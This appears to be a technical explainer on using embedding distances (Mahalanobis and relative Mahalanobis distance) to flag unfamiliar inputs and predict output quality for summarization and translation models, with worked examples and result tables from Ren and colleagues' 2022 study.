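# Embedding distance as a predictor of summary and translation quality

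## Summarizers, translators and the problem of knowing when they fail

A conditional language model is a program that generates one text from another. A summarizer turns a news article into a sentence or a paragraph, and a translator turns an English sentence into a French one. The program also converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers (vectors) that reflect their content and wording. Embedding distance measures how far those vectors are from the vectors of known texts, usually the training data. If a new article's embedding is far from those of the summarizer's training data, there is some reason to distrust the summary.

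Summarization and translation models produce fluent text for nearly any input, and a reader who needs a summary or a translation usually can't check it against the source. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that unfamiliar inputs may hurt text generators more than they hurt classifiers. An early mistake affects every later word, and there are far more possible bad outputs because the model can produce any sequence of words. They propose a warning score that uses only vectors the model already computes, and they tested it on summarization and translation.

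### How the model gets from one text to the other

Ren and colleagues worked with the Transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It consists of an encoder and a decoder.

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The English-German model of Vaswani and colleagues had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. In that model, the encoder gives each token a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through six layers. Each layer applies self-attention, which adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information from all the tokens in the text, with larger weights where the vectors match better. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" appears nearby.

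The decoder then writes the output one token at a time. At each step it runs the tokens written so far through its own stack of layers. A mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones, and an extra operation in each layer, cross-attention, mixes in the encoder's final vectors, which is how the source text influences the output. A linear transformation and a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities adding up to one, then convert the last layer's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The decoding procedure picks a token, appends it and repeats the step until an end marker comes up. In practice it often keeps several partial outputs at once, and the translator that Ren and colleagues trained keeps ten.

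Each run produces one final-layer encoder vector per input token and one final-layer decoder vector per output token. Ren and colleagues average the encoder vectors into a single input embedding and the decoder vectors into a single output embedding. Averaging loses a lot of detail, but it gives a ten-word sentence and a thousand-word article vectors of the same length, so either one can be compared with the training data using a distance formula.

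Most current large language models keep only the decoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GPT, Llama and Qwen as decoder-only models and adds that encoder-decoder models remain relevant for translation and summarization, where input and output are clearly separate texts.

### The copyright notice

Ren and colleagues used PEGASUS as their summarizer, a model pre-trained to regenerate important sentences removed from documents. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) on XSum. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (2018) introduced this dataset, which contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with its professionally written opening sentence as the summary.

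Then they ran the BBC summarizer on a dataset that combines articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In one article, a man in Kansas City fled the police, crashed his car into a bridge and jumped into a creek in his underwear. In another, a man in Dorset found a skull-shaped crisp in his packet. The model's summary of each was "All images are copyrighted." Human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible mark. Ren and colleagues describe this as a common failure on articles from a publisher the model had not trained on. They name the publisher as CNN, although their slides for the paper label the creek story a DailyMail article. That label is unsurprising, since the Daily Mail supplies two thirds of the dataset's pairs, according to a University of Edinburgh course.

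The paper does not identify the source of the sentence. It reads like web page boilerplate, and the BBC summaries came from web pages, so it probably recurs in the training summaries. That would fit *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), which found that summarizers tend to produce text that is common in their training data when they are uncertain how to continue. But this explanation is a guess, and the same model wrote good summaries of other articles from the same two publishers.

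### Near and far from the training data

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a source unlike the training data. This difference is a matter of degree, and Ren and colleagues sort their summarization test sets into two groups. The near-shift sets, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, contain news from other publishers, with Newsroom covering 38 major publications. The far-shift sets contain other kinds of text, namely stories from a Reddit forum, forum threads and casual chats (the SAMSum set).

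They checked the grouping by dividing the number of distinct words each test set shares with the XSum training data by the number that occur in either. The overlap was 32.4% for held-out XSum articles, 31.1% for CNN/DailyMail and 10.4% for SAMSum, and runs of two, three and four words showed the same pattern. So the near group is close to the training data, at least on the surface. This makes the copyright notice more worrying, because the summarizer broke down on articles that share almost as much vocabulary with its training data as its own test set does.

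Translation has no such clean split. The English-French translator's training data came from WMT15, a shared-task collection, and its test sets include other WMT news, legal, medical and software text, the Koran, film subtitles and Reddit comments. A single sentence gives less evidence of its source than a whole article does.

### Two ways to guess quality without a reference

The model's own probabilities are the cheapest warning sign. If the output has tokens $y_1 \dots y_T$ and the input is $x$, perplexity is

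$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

where $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ in light of the input and the tokens before it. Suppose a four-token output had probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Their product is 1/16, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. On average the model was as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean it put all its probability on each token it wrote.

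Training pushes the model to give high probability to good reference texts, so low perplexity should go with good output, and on familiar inputs it does to some extent. But a stock sentence can be highly probable and have nothing to do with the article. Larger models have the same problem. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the probability of a whole output is a limited sign of its quality, even though the same models give well-calibrated probabilities for single tokens, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question.

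The option that takes more compute is a quality-estimation model, a separate network that scores an output against its source. Ren and colleagues compare their distances with two of these for translation. COMET is a large multilingual language model fine-tuned on human judgements of translations. Prism is a multilingual translation model, trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages, whose perplexity on the translation serves as the score. For summaries, they use a natural language inference score, which estimates whether the summary follows from the article. All of these can run on a live user's text because none requires a reference, a correct output that a person wrote beforehand. Ren and colleagues use reference-based metrics to grade the predictors afterwards, on test sets that come with references.

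### What counts as a good output

The most direct way to measure quality is to ask people. Ren and colleagues had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness to the article and fluency, then divided the median rating by five. Because human ratings are expensive, they collected them for only 100 examples from each of four datasets. The standard deviation among raters was 0.15 to 0.18 on the rescaled ratings, or 0.75 to 0.9 points on the original scale.

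ROUGE is the usual automatic metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the summary shares with the reference, ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. The copyright notice shares no words with the reference summary of the creek story, so its ROUGE-1 is zero. BLEU is the older standard for translation. It measures the share of the output's runs of one to four words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short, and is usually reported on a scale of 0 to 100. Ren and colleagues' translator scored 39.9 on a standard news test, but they rely mainly on BLEURT, a neural network that compares the output with the reference and returns a score that mostly falls between 0 and 1. Earlier work had found that such metrics agree with human judges much better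 than counting shared words does.

Word overlap has well-known faults. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 XSum test samples by hand and found that 54% of the references contained names or facts missing from the article. A summary that sticks to the article can't fully match such a reference. Inaccurate summaries can also score well. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) shows systems summarizing an article about a politician named Zac Smith and inventing a "Nigel Goldsmith", in fluent sentences that did well on ROUGE.

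Comparing across datasets adds another distortion, as the results of Ren and colleagues for their BBC summarizer show:

| Test set | Shift from the training data | ROUGE-1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | none | 0.474 | 0.698 |
| CNN/DailyMail | near | 0.226 | 0.624 |
| Reddit stories | far | 0.140 | 0.450 |
| SAMSum chats | far | 0.210 | 0.376 |

Between XSum and CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 falls by half while the human rating falls by about a tenth. Length probably explains much of that gap. Tejaswin and colleagues put the average test reference at 21 words for XSum and 54 for CNN/DailyMail. The common version of ROUGE-1 balances the share of the summary's words found in the reference against the share of the reference's words found in the summary, so a 21-word summary can't score above 0.56 against a 54-word reference, even if every word matches. ROUGE-1 also ranks the Reddit summaries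 below the chat summaries, while the human raters ranked them the other way round. For summaries of unfamiliar text, then, the human ratings deserve the most weight, even though the sample is small.

### Grading the warning score itself

A detector of unfamiliar inputs should give out-of-distribution (OOD) texts higher scores than familiar ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it does so for one random text of each kind. Suppose two OOD articles score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first OOD article scores higher than all three familiar ones and the second scores higher than two of them, so the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would give 1. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off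 score.

Values below 0.5 mean that the score does worse than chance. Ren and colleagues got 0.424 when they used perplexity to tell CNN/DailyMail inputs from XSum inputs. More often than not, the BBC summarizer gave its summaries of the unfamiliar CNN/DailyMail articles a lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles.

A quality predictor can be judged by how closely its ranking of outputs matches the ranking from people or a metric. Kendall's tau measures this agreement as the share of output pairs that the two rankings order alike minus the share that they order oppositely. Suppose raters give four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a predictor gives the same four 0.3, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the six pairs, the predictor misorders only the first two summaries, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67. For scores where high means bad, such as perplexity, Ren and colleagues flip the sign so that a positive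 tau always means a useful predictor. Taus in this field tend to be small. Perplexity had a tau of 0.256 against human ratings on XSum, which means it put about 63% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties.

### Unfamiliar input and bad output

AUROC here measures how well a score identifies inputs that are unlike the training data, while tau measures how well it identifies bad outputs. The copyright notice is a case of both, but a model can also produce a good output from an unfamiliar input or a bad output from a familiar one.

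The BBC summarizer condensed a CNN/DailyMail story about the manager of Rangers football club into one accurate sentence, which the raters scored 0.8. Ren and colleagues' translator did better on legal text than on held-out sentences from its own training collection, with an average BLEURT of 0.781 against 0.674. But Nigel Goldsmith, the invented politician, appeared in summaries of XSum articles by systems trained on XSum. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have rejected the Rangers summary and accepted the ones that named Goldsmith. This matters for selective generation, where a product shows an output only if its predicted quality is high enough.

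The two are still correlated, because average quality drops as the inputs become more unusual. The human ratings in the table fall from 0.698 on BBC articles to 0.376 on chats. This makes pooled results easy to misread. If a test mixes BBC articles and chats, a score that only separates news from chat will get a positive tau, even though it can't identify the worse of two BBC summaries.

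## How the distance scores are computed

Ren and colleagues start from the input and output embeddings, which in symbols are

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i \qquad\qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i$$

where $h_i$ is the encoder's final-layer vector for the $i$-th of $L$ input tokens and $g_i$ is the decoder's final-layer vector for the $i$-th of $T$ output tokens. The remaining steps turn each average into a single number that rises as the text becomes less like the training data.

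### Fitting a Gaussian to the training data

The method fits a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, to embeddings of the training data. A Gaussian has a mean $\mu$, the centre of the data, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For the summarizer, Ren and colleagues ran 10,000 XSum articles through the encoder and computed the mean and covariance of the resulting input embeddings. They fitted a separate Gaussian to the output embeddings, which they obtained by passing the reference summaries through the decoder as if the model had written them. They fitted the translator's two Gaussians using 100,000 English-French sentence pairs from WMT15.

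The Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a new vector $z$ from such a Gaussian is

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance in the middle rescales every direction by how much the training data vary along it. Suppose a vector lies 10 units from the mean. In a direction where the training data have a standard deviation of 10, that offset adds 1 to the MD. Where the standard deviation is 1, the same offset adds 100. One can also write the MD as a sum over the principal directions of the data,

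$$\text{MD}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $l_j$ is the offset along direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training data along it, and $d$ is the number of dimensions.

The average MD over the texts used for the fit is exactly $d$. The translator's vectors have 512 numbers, so a typical sentence from its training data scores about 512 rather than near zero. Each of the 512 directions adds about 1 to the score.

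### Distance as a log-likelihood

MD has a probabilistic reading. If $p(z)$ is a Gaussian's density at $z$, then

$$-2\log p(z) = \text{MD}(z) + \log|\Sigma| + d\log(2\pi)$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The last two terms are the same for every text. Ranking texts by MD therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

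Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) brought this score to neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They studied image classifiers, which can give very confident answers about images unlike anything in their training data. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the classifier's internal vectors, with a single covariance shared by all classes, and scored each image by its MD to the nearest class mean. They justified this by showing that if the classes are Gaussians with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of the same softmax form that the classifier uses. This makes the Gaussian shape plausible but doesn't prove it, since other distributions can also lead to a softmax.

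In one of their tests, a classifier trained on small photographs in ten classes had to reject pictures of house numbers. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, it rejected 54.5% of the house numbers using the plain MD and 32.5% using its top probability. Slightly perturbing the input and combining weighted scores from several layers raised the MD's rejection rate to 96.4%. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the field has since settled on using only the last layer before the classifier's output scores, which is close to what Ren and colleagues do with a text generator.

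A summarizer has no classes, so the distance score uses one Gaussian fitted to all the training inputs. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), who studied how to detect requests that a chatbot doesn't support, call this the marginal version in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* and suggest it for cases without labels. It can perform much worse than fitting one Gaussian per class. When Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) tried to separate two similar collections of small photographs in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, a single Gaussian got an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, while one Gaussian per class got 0.75.

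### Subtracting a background

The 2021 paper explains why even 0.75 was low. It splits the MD into its principal directions and finds that the unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Familiar and unfamiliar images had similar offsets in the remaining directions, but those directions still added a lot to the total, and their noise obscured the difference.

Ren, Fort and colleagues illustrated this effect in a simulation, drawing points with 1,024 coordinates from two classes. The classes differed only in the first coordinate, where their means were −1 and 1 and the standard deviation was 0.25. The unfamiliar points were centered around −3 and 3 in that coordinate, eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds about 64 to the MD. Each of the other 1,023 coordinates adds 1 on average, but their sum varies with a standard deviation of about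 45 among both familiar and unfamiliar points. This variation partly obscures the gap of 64, and MD reached an AUROC of only 0.83.

Their fix is the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). They fit an additional Gaussian to the whole training set, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the MD to this background Gaussian from the MD to the nearest class. The two Gaussians are almost identical in the 1,023 uninformative coordinates, so the contributions from those coordinates cancel. The AUROC rose to 1 in the simulation and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the real photographs. The idea came from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), which showed that background statistics can cause generative models of images and of DNA to assign misleading likelihoods, and that comparing each likelihood with one from a background model corrects for this.

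RMD doesn't always improve on MD. On chatbot requests, it raised the AUROC of a pre-trained language model from 0.755 to 0.920. But after the model was fine-tuned on the familiar requests, MD scored 0.979 and RMD 0.976. Ren, Fort and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions, leaving RMD little to subtract.

For summarization and translation, Ren and colleagues needed a new background, because the pooled training data already serve as the foreground. They chose text from the web at large. The input score is

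$$\text{RMD}_{\text{input}}(z) = \text{MD}_{\text{input}}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

where $\text{MD}_0$ is the distance to a Gaussian fitted to the input embeddings of the background texts. The 2021 version compared one class with the training data as a whole. This one compares the training data with everything else, so a BBC-style article scores low because it is closer to the BBC than to the average web page.

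The background for the summarizer is C4, a large collection of English web documents. For the translator, which works on single sentences, it is ParaCrawl, a collection of English-French sentence pairs from the web. Ren and colleagues aimed to make the background as general as possible. To test how much the choice matters, they replaced ParaCrawl with C4 cut into sentences. The AUROC of the input score changed by 0.05 or less on eight of nine test sets and by 0.12 on the legal texts. They conclude that the method is robust and that both backgrounds rank the test sets identically. The rankings by AUROC are not quite identical, since the software texts are the second most detectable set with ParaCrawl but the fourth with C4. With either background, subtitles are the most detectable and legal texts the least.

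### Model-written text as the output background

The output score has the same form. Ren and colleagues fitted its foreground Gaussian to reference summaries or translations that people wrote, and its background Gaussian to the outputs the model produced from the web texts.

The background Gaussian is fitted to the model's outputs partly because web documents don't come with reference summaries. Using outputs also helps detect failures. The model is more likely to write something defective on unfamiliar input, so the background Gaussian covers the region of the vector space where defective outputs lie. If "All images are copyrighted" is a common output for web pages, its vector should be close to the background and far from the BBC references. Such an output gets a high score even though the sentence is fluent and the model gave it a high probability.

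The two Gaussians therefore differ in authorship as well as topic. Every output scored in practice is model-written, so any general difference between human and machine writing raises all the scores together. This has little effect on rankings, but a high output RMD can reflect machine-like phrasing, an unfamiliar subject or a failed output, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A worked example in two dimensions

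Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates. The training Gaussian has mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in every direction, and the background Gaussian has mean (2, 0) and variance 4 in every direction. MD to the training data is then the squared distance from (0, 0), and MD to the background is the squared distance from (2, 0) divided by 4.

| Point | MD to training data | MD to background | RMD |
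|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 3.25 | 5.75 |

Plain MD gives (3, 0) and (0, 3) the same score, because both are three units from the training mean. RMD ranks (3, 0) as less familiar than (0, 3), because (3, 0) is one unit from the centre of the background and looks like ordinary web text. The point (0, 3) is unusual for the training data but also fairly unusual for web text.

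With these numbers, the RMD is lowest at (−2/3, 0), not at the training mean, because subtracting the background distance moves the minimum away from the web average. The RMD there is about −1.33, and points with equal RMD form circles around that point.

Ren and colleagues treat a negative RMD as a sign of familiar text and a positive one as a sign of unfamiliar text. That is only a rough guide, because the subtraction leaves out a term. The full log-likelihood ratio between the two Gaussians is

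$$\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\text{RMD}(z) - \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}\Big)$$

where $p_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ belong to the background. In the example the determinants are 16 and 1, so the two Gaussians are equally likely where the RMD is log 16, or about 2.77. The point (1, 0) has a positive RMD of 0.75, yet its density under the training Gaussian is 2.75 times its density under the background.

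This correction is small in two dimensions but grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose both Gaussians have 512 dimensions and the same mean, and the background has twice the variance in every direction. An ordinary training text then has an MD of about 512 and a background MD of about 256, so its RMD is about +256. A cut-off at zero would therefore reject nearly all the training data. The two Gaussians give equal likelihoods at an RMD of 512 × log 2, or about 355. The missing term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect AUROC, Kendall's tau or any other measure that depends only on ranking. A cut-off is better set from the scores of held-out familiar texts.

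### Directions that cancel

If we add a third coordinate in which both Gaussians have mean 0 and variance 1, a text's value there adds the same amount to both distances, so it cancels in the subtraction. This is useful when the coordinate reflects something like sentence length or ordinary grammar that varies in the same way in news and on the web, because that variation would otherwise be noise, as in the simulation with 1,024 coordinates.

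The same arithmetic can hide a real anomaly. The point (0, 0, 10) is ten standard deviations from the training mean, and its plain MD is 100. Its background MD is 101, so its RMD is −1, the same as that of the training mean. A text that is unusual in a way equally rare in both collections can therefore score the same as a typical training text. RMD is good at finding text that resembles the background more than the training data, but weak on text that resembles neither.

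A related problem arises if the background varies less than the training data in some direction. With a training variance of 4 and a background variance of 1, a text $t$ units from a shared mean contributes $t^2/4 - t^2$, which becomes more negative as $t$ grows. Web text is a good choice of background because its breadth makes this less likely, but it could still happen in some of the 512 directions. Reporting plain MD next to RMD would reveal both problems with almost no extra computation, since MD is already part of the RMD calculation.

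### The logistic-regression version

Ren and colleagues train a logistic regression classifier to separate the training-data vectors from the background vectors. The classifier gives each coordinate a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and turns the sum into a probability. Their binary-logits score is the sum for the background class before it is converted to a probability. The score has an input version and an output version, and both use the same data as the corresponding RMD, except that the output version takes the model's own outputs as features.

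The two methods are closely related. If the two sets are the same size and both Gaussian, the log odds that a vector belongs to the background are half its RMD plus a constant. If their covariances are also equal, the squared terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, as in logistic regression. The same cancellation links Lee's shared covariance to the softmax.

If the covariances in the two-dimensional example were equal, so that the background also had a variance of 1, the RMD would simplify to $4x - 4$, where $x$ is the first coordinate. The point (0, 3) would score −4, the same as the training mean, and the point (−100, 0), far from the training data, would score −404 and count as the most familiar of the three. A linear score only measures how far a text lies toward the background side. With separate covariances, the RMD's contours curve around the training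 data, at least when the background is the broader distribution.

The binary-logits score separates the summarizer's training source from other news almost perfectly, but its scores for other news largely overlap with those for far-shift text such as chats. RMD places other news between the training source and far-shift text. The binary-logits classifier is trained only to tell BBC articles from everything else, so its training doesn't teach it to score the rest by how different they are. However, for 512 dimensions, RMD estimates 263,680 parameters while logistic regression learns 513, so the linear version is the safer choice when data are scarce.

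### Nearest neighbours

Both RMD and MD assume that the embeddings are roughly Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the vectors of an image classifier failed a standard statistical test of normality for every class. Their method, which doesn't need this assumption, scales every vector to length one and uses the straight-line distance from the new vector to its $k$-th closest training vector as the score. A text with many close neighbours gets a low score and counts as familiar.

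The nearest-neighbour score and MD were tested on five sets of unfamiliar images, using a cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar ones. The nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of the unfamiliar images on average, and MD accepted 38%. MD did better on house numbers, accepting 9% against 28% for the nearest-neighbour score, but worse on photographs of places, accepting 84% against 48%.

Ren and colleagues added this score to their comparison with $k = 1000$, the setting recommended for images. On summarization inputs it beat RMD on CNN/DailyMail and lost on the other four test sets. They point out that 1,000 may be wrong for text and that finding a better value would require a separate validation set, which RMD doesn't need. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to nearest neighbours, but a practitioner would also have to choose $k$.

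The method also must store all the training vectors. For 100,000 sentences and 512 dimensions, that is 51.2 million numbers, about 195 times as many as a mean and a full inverse covariance matrix contain. Sun and colleagues reply that approximate search finds neighbours among billions of vectors in milliseconds, and that their method avoids inverting the covariance matrix, a step that can be numerically unstable.

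### Estimating the covariance

That instability is a concern because a covariance matrix for 512 dimensions, which is symmetric, has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries. If there are fewer texts than dimensions, the data don't vary in some directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on out-of-domain detection. They fine-tuned a language model with 768-number vectors on five examples of each type of request to a voice assistant, then varied the number of examples used to estimate the covariance. For the same model, the AUROC rose from 0.85 with 60 examples to 0.99 with 30,000, and most of the improvement came in the first 400.

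When more data aren't available, one can correct the matrix. Shrinkage mixes the estimate with a simple matrix that has the same average variance in all directions:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances and $I$ is the identity matrix. Talur and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. The Ledoit-Wolf estimator is a variant that calculates $\alpha$ from the data. In the five-example setting, shrinkage raised the AUROC on the voice-assistant data from 0.85 to 0.94, but it made no difference with 1,500 examples on another dataset.

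Even with enough data, some directions may have almost no variance. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found variances as small as $10^{-12}$ in the vectors of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. An offset of 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the MD, so rounding errors can outweigh everything else. Their method, robust density estimation, first uses a non-linear form of principal component analysis to reduce the vectors to the few components that explain most of the variation. It then fits the Gaussian to the subset of points with the most compact covariance (the minimum covariance determinant), so that outliers don't stretch it. They used it to find texts in which an attacker had swapped words to fool a classifier, and it had the best area under the curve in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. The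 same numerical problem arises in finding bad summaries, though the task is different.

Ren and colleagues mention no such correction. The translator probably doesn't need one, with 195 sentences per dimension, but it is less clear whether the summarizer does. The large version of PEGASUS has vectors of 1,024 numbers, so its covariance has 524,800 distinct entries, estimated from only 10,000 articles, or about ten articles per dimension. For Gaussian data, the standard formula implies that new articles from the same source would have MDs about 11% higher on average than the articles used for the fit, so a cut-off taken from the fitting articles would reject too many ordinary ones. For the translator, the inflation is about 0.5%.

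*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix at test time, which improved both MD and RMD on unfamiliar images that resemble the training set.

### What the scores cost to run

Most of the computation happens once, in advance. It includes running the model on the background texts and, for the output score, generating a full summary or translation of each one.

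After that, scoring takes little extra computation because the model computes the vectors anyway. One MD with 512 dimensions takes about 262,000 multiplications for the matrix. Input and output RMD together need four MDs, or about a million multiplications per text. In the Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, each of the twelve feed-forward layers uses about 2.1 million weights for every token, so the scores add almost nothing to the total. By contrast, sampling ten outputs and comparing them multiplies the inference time by ten.

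Another advantage of the input score is that it can be computed before the decoder writes anything, so a product can refuse an unfamiliar article without generating a summary. The output score can only be computed from the finished text.

### Tracing the score to single sentences

An RMD doesn't show which part of an article is unfamiliar. To find out, Ren and colleagues suggest leaving out one sentence at a time, recomputing the score, and subtracting it from the score of the whole article. A positive difference means that the sentence made the article look less familiar.

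Suppose an article in the two-dimensional example has four equally long sentences, three with average vectors at (0, 0) and one at (4, 0). The article's embedding is (1, 0) and its RMD is 0.75. Without the sentence at (4, 0), the embedding is (0, 0) and the RMD is −1, so that sentence's score is 0.75 − (−1) = 1.75. Without one of the others, the embedding is (4/3, 0) and the RMD is 1.67, so each of those sentences scores 0.75 − 1.67 = −0.92. Ren and colleagues show the same pattern in a Newsroom article that contained tweets with emojis, where the tweets had positive scores and the main text had negative ones.

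In a real model, removing a sentence also changes the vectors of all the others, because self-attention mixes information across the whole text. An article with 20 sentences therefore needs 21 runs of the encoder, one for the full text and one for each removal. Sentence length also affects the results. If the other vectors stayed fixed, removing a sentence would shift the average in proportion to the sentence's share of the tokens, so a very strange sentence of three words could get a smaller score than a slightly odd one of forty. Ren and colleagues suggest the method as a possible way to visualize the score and illustrate it with that one article. They do not test whether the highlighted sentences cause bad summaries.

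## How well distance recognizes unfamiliar documents and sentences

In 2022, Ren and colleagues tested their scores on the BBC summarizer and the English-French translator. For each outside dataset, they pooled its texts with held-out texts from the model's own training source and computed the AUROC.

### Articles, forum posts and chats

The summarizer's results were:

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forum threads | SAMSum chats |
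|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input binary logits | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output binary logits | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |

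Both versions of RMD score above 0.99 on the three far-shift sets, and even plain input MD scores at least 0.974, so the methods differ mainly on the two news sets. On CNN/DailyMail, subtracting the background distance raises the input score from 0.651 to 0.828, while the output score starts at 0.944 and gains little.

AUROC averages over all cut-offs, so it doesn't show how many articles a filter would catch at any one of them. If the scores of both sources followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that let through 95% of BBC articles would catch roughly 14% of the CNN/DailyMail articles with input MD, 38% with input RMD (AUROC 0.828) and 79% with output RMD.

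The natural language inference score got 0.440 on CNN/DailyMail and at most 0.743 on any set. It measures faithfulness, and a faithful summary of an unfamiliar article should pass, so these results aren't really a fault.

Perplexity recognizes unfamiliar documents somewhat better when it is averaged over several runs with dropout left on. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards makes each run slightly different. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, is a common way to measure uncertainty. With ten runs per article, Ren and colleagues got 0.497 on CNN/DailyMail, up from 0.424 but still at chance, and 0.774 on Newsroom. Five runs gave almost the same results. Output RMD did better on all five sets with a single run.

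The binary-logits classifier performs best on both news sets, but its input score has nearly the same AUROC on CNN/DailyMail (0.997) as on the chats (0.998). RMD's AUROCs are further apart, at 0.828 and 0.999. The classifier is therefore the better choice for a product that must refuse everything except BBC-style news, and RMD is better for one that should summarize other news but refuse chats. Ren and colleagues support the choice of RMD with plots of the score distributions but report no AUROC for other news against chats, so the size of its advantage there is unclear.

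### Sentences to translate

Sentences are harder to place than articles, and the translator's AUROCs are lower:

| Test set | Input MD | Input RMD | Output RMD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.786 | 0.570 |
| News discussions, 2015 (development) | 0.671 | 0.866 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| News discussions, 2015 (test) | 0.670 | 0.863 | 0.861 | 0.494 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.355 | 0.392 |
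| Medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 0.363 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.939 | 0.657 |
| Software | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.951 | 0.343 |
| Subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.359 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.922 | 0.633 |

Excluding the legal texts, input RMD scores range from 0.798 to 0.969. The background matters more here than it did for summaries. For example, it raises the input score on Reddit comments from 0.668 to 0.943.

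Perplexity has an AUROC below 0.5 on six of the nine sets. In about two of every three comparisons, the translator was more confident on software text than on a held-out sentence from its own training collection. Yet it translated software text worse, with an average BLEURT of 0.588 against 0.674 for the held-out sentences. Subtitles follow the same pattern. Perhaps menu labels and film dialogue are short and formulaic enough for the model to find a likely-looking translation whether or not it is right. The quality-estimation models COMET and Prism also had low AUROCs, between 0.435 and 0.724, but they weren't designed to identify a text's source.

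### The legal texts

Input RMD scored 0.389 on the legal texts, which means that the legal sentence looked more familiar than the held-out one in about 61% of pairs. No other measure did much better, and the highest result was 0.511, for input MD.

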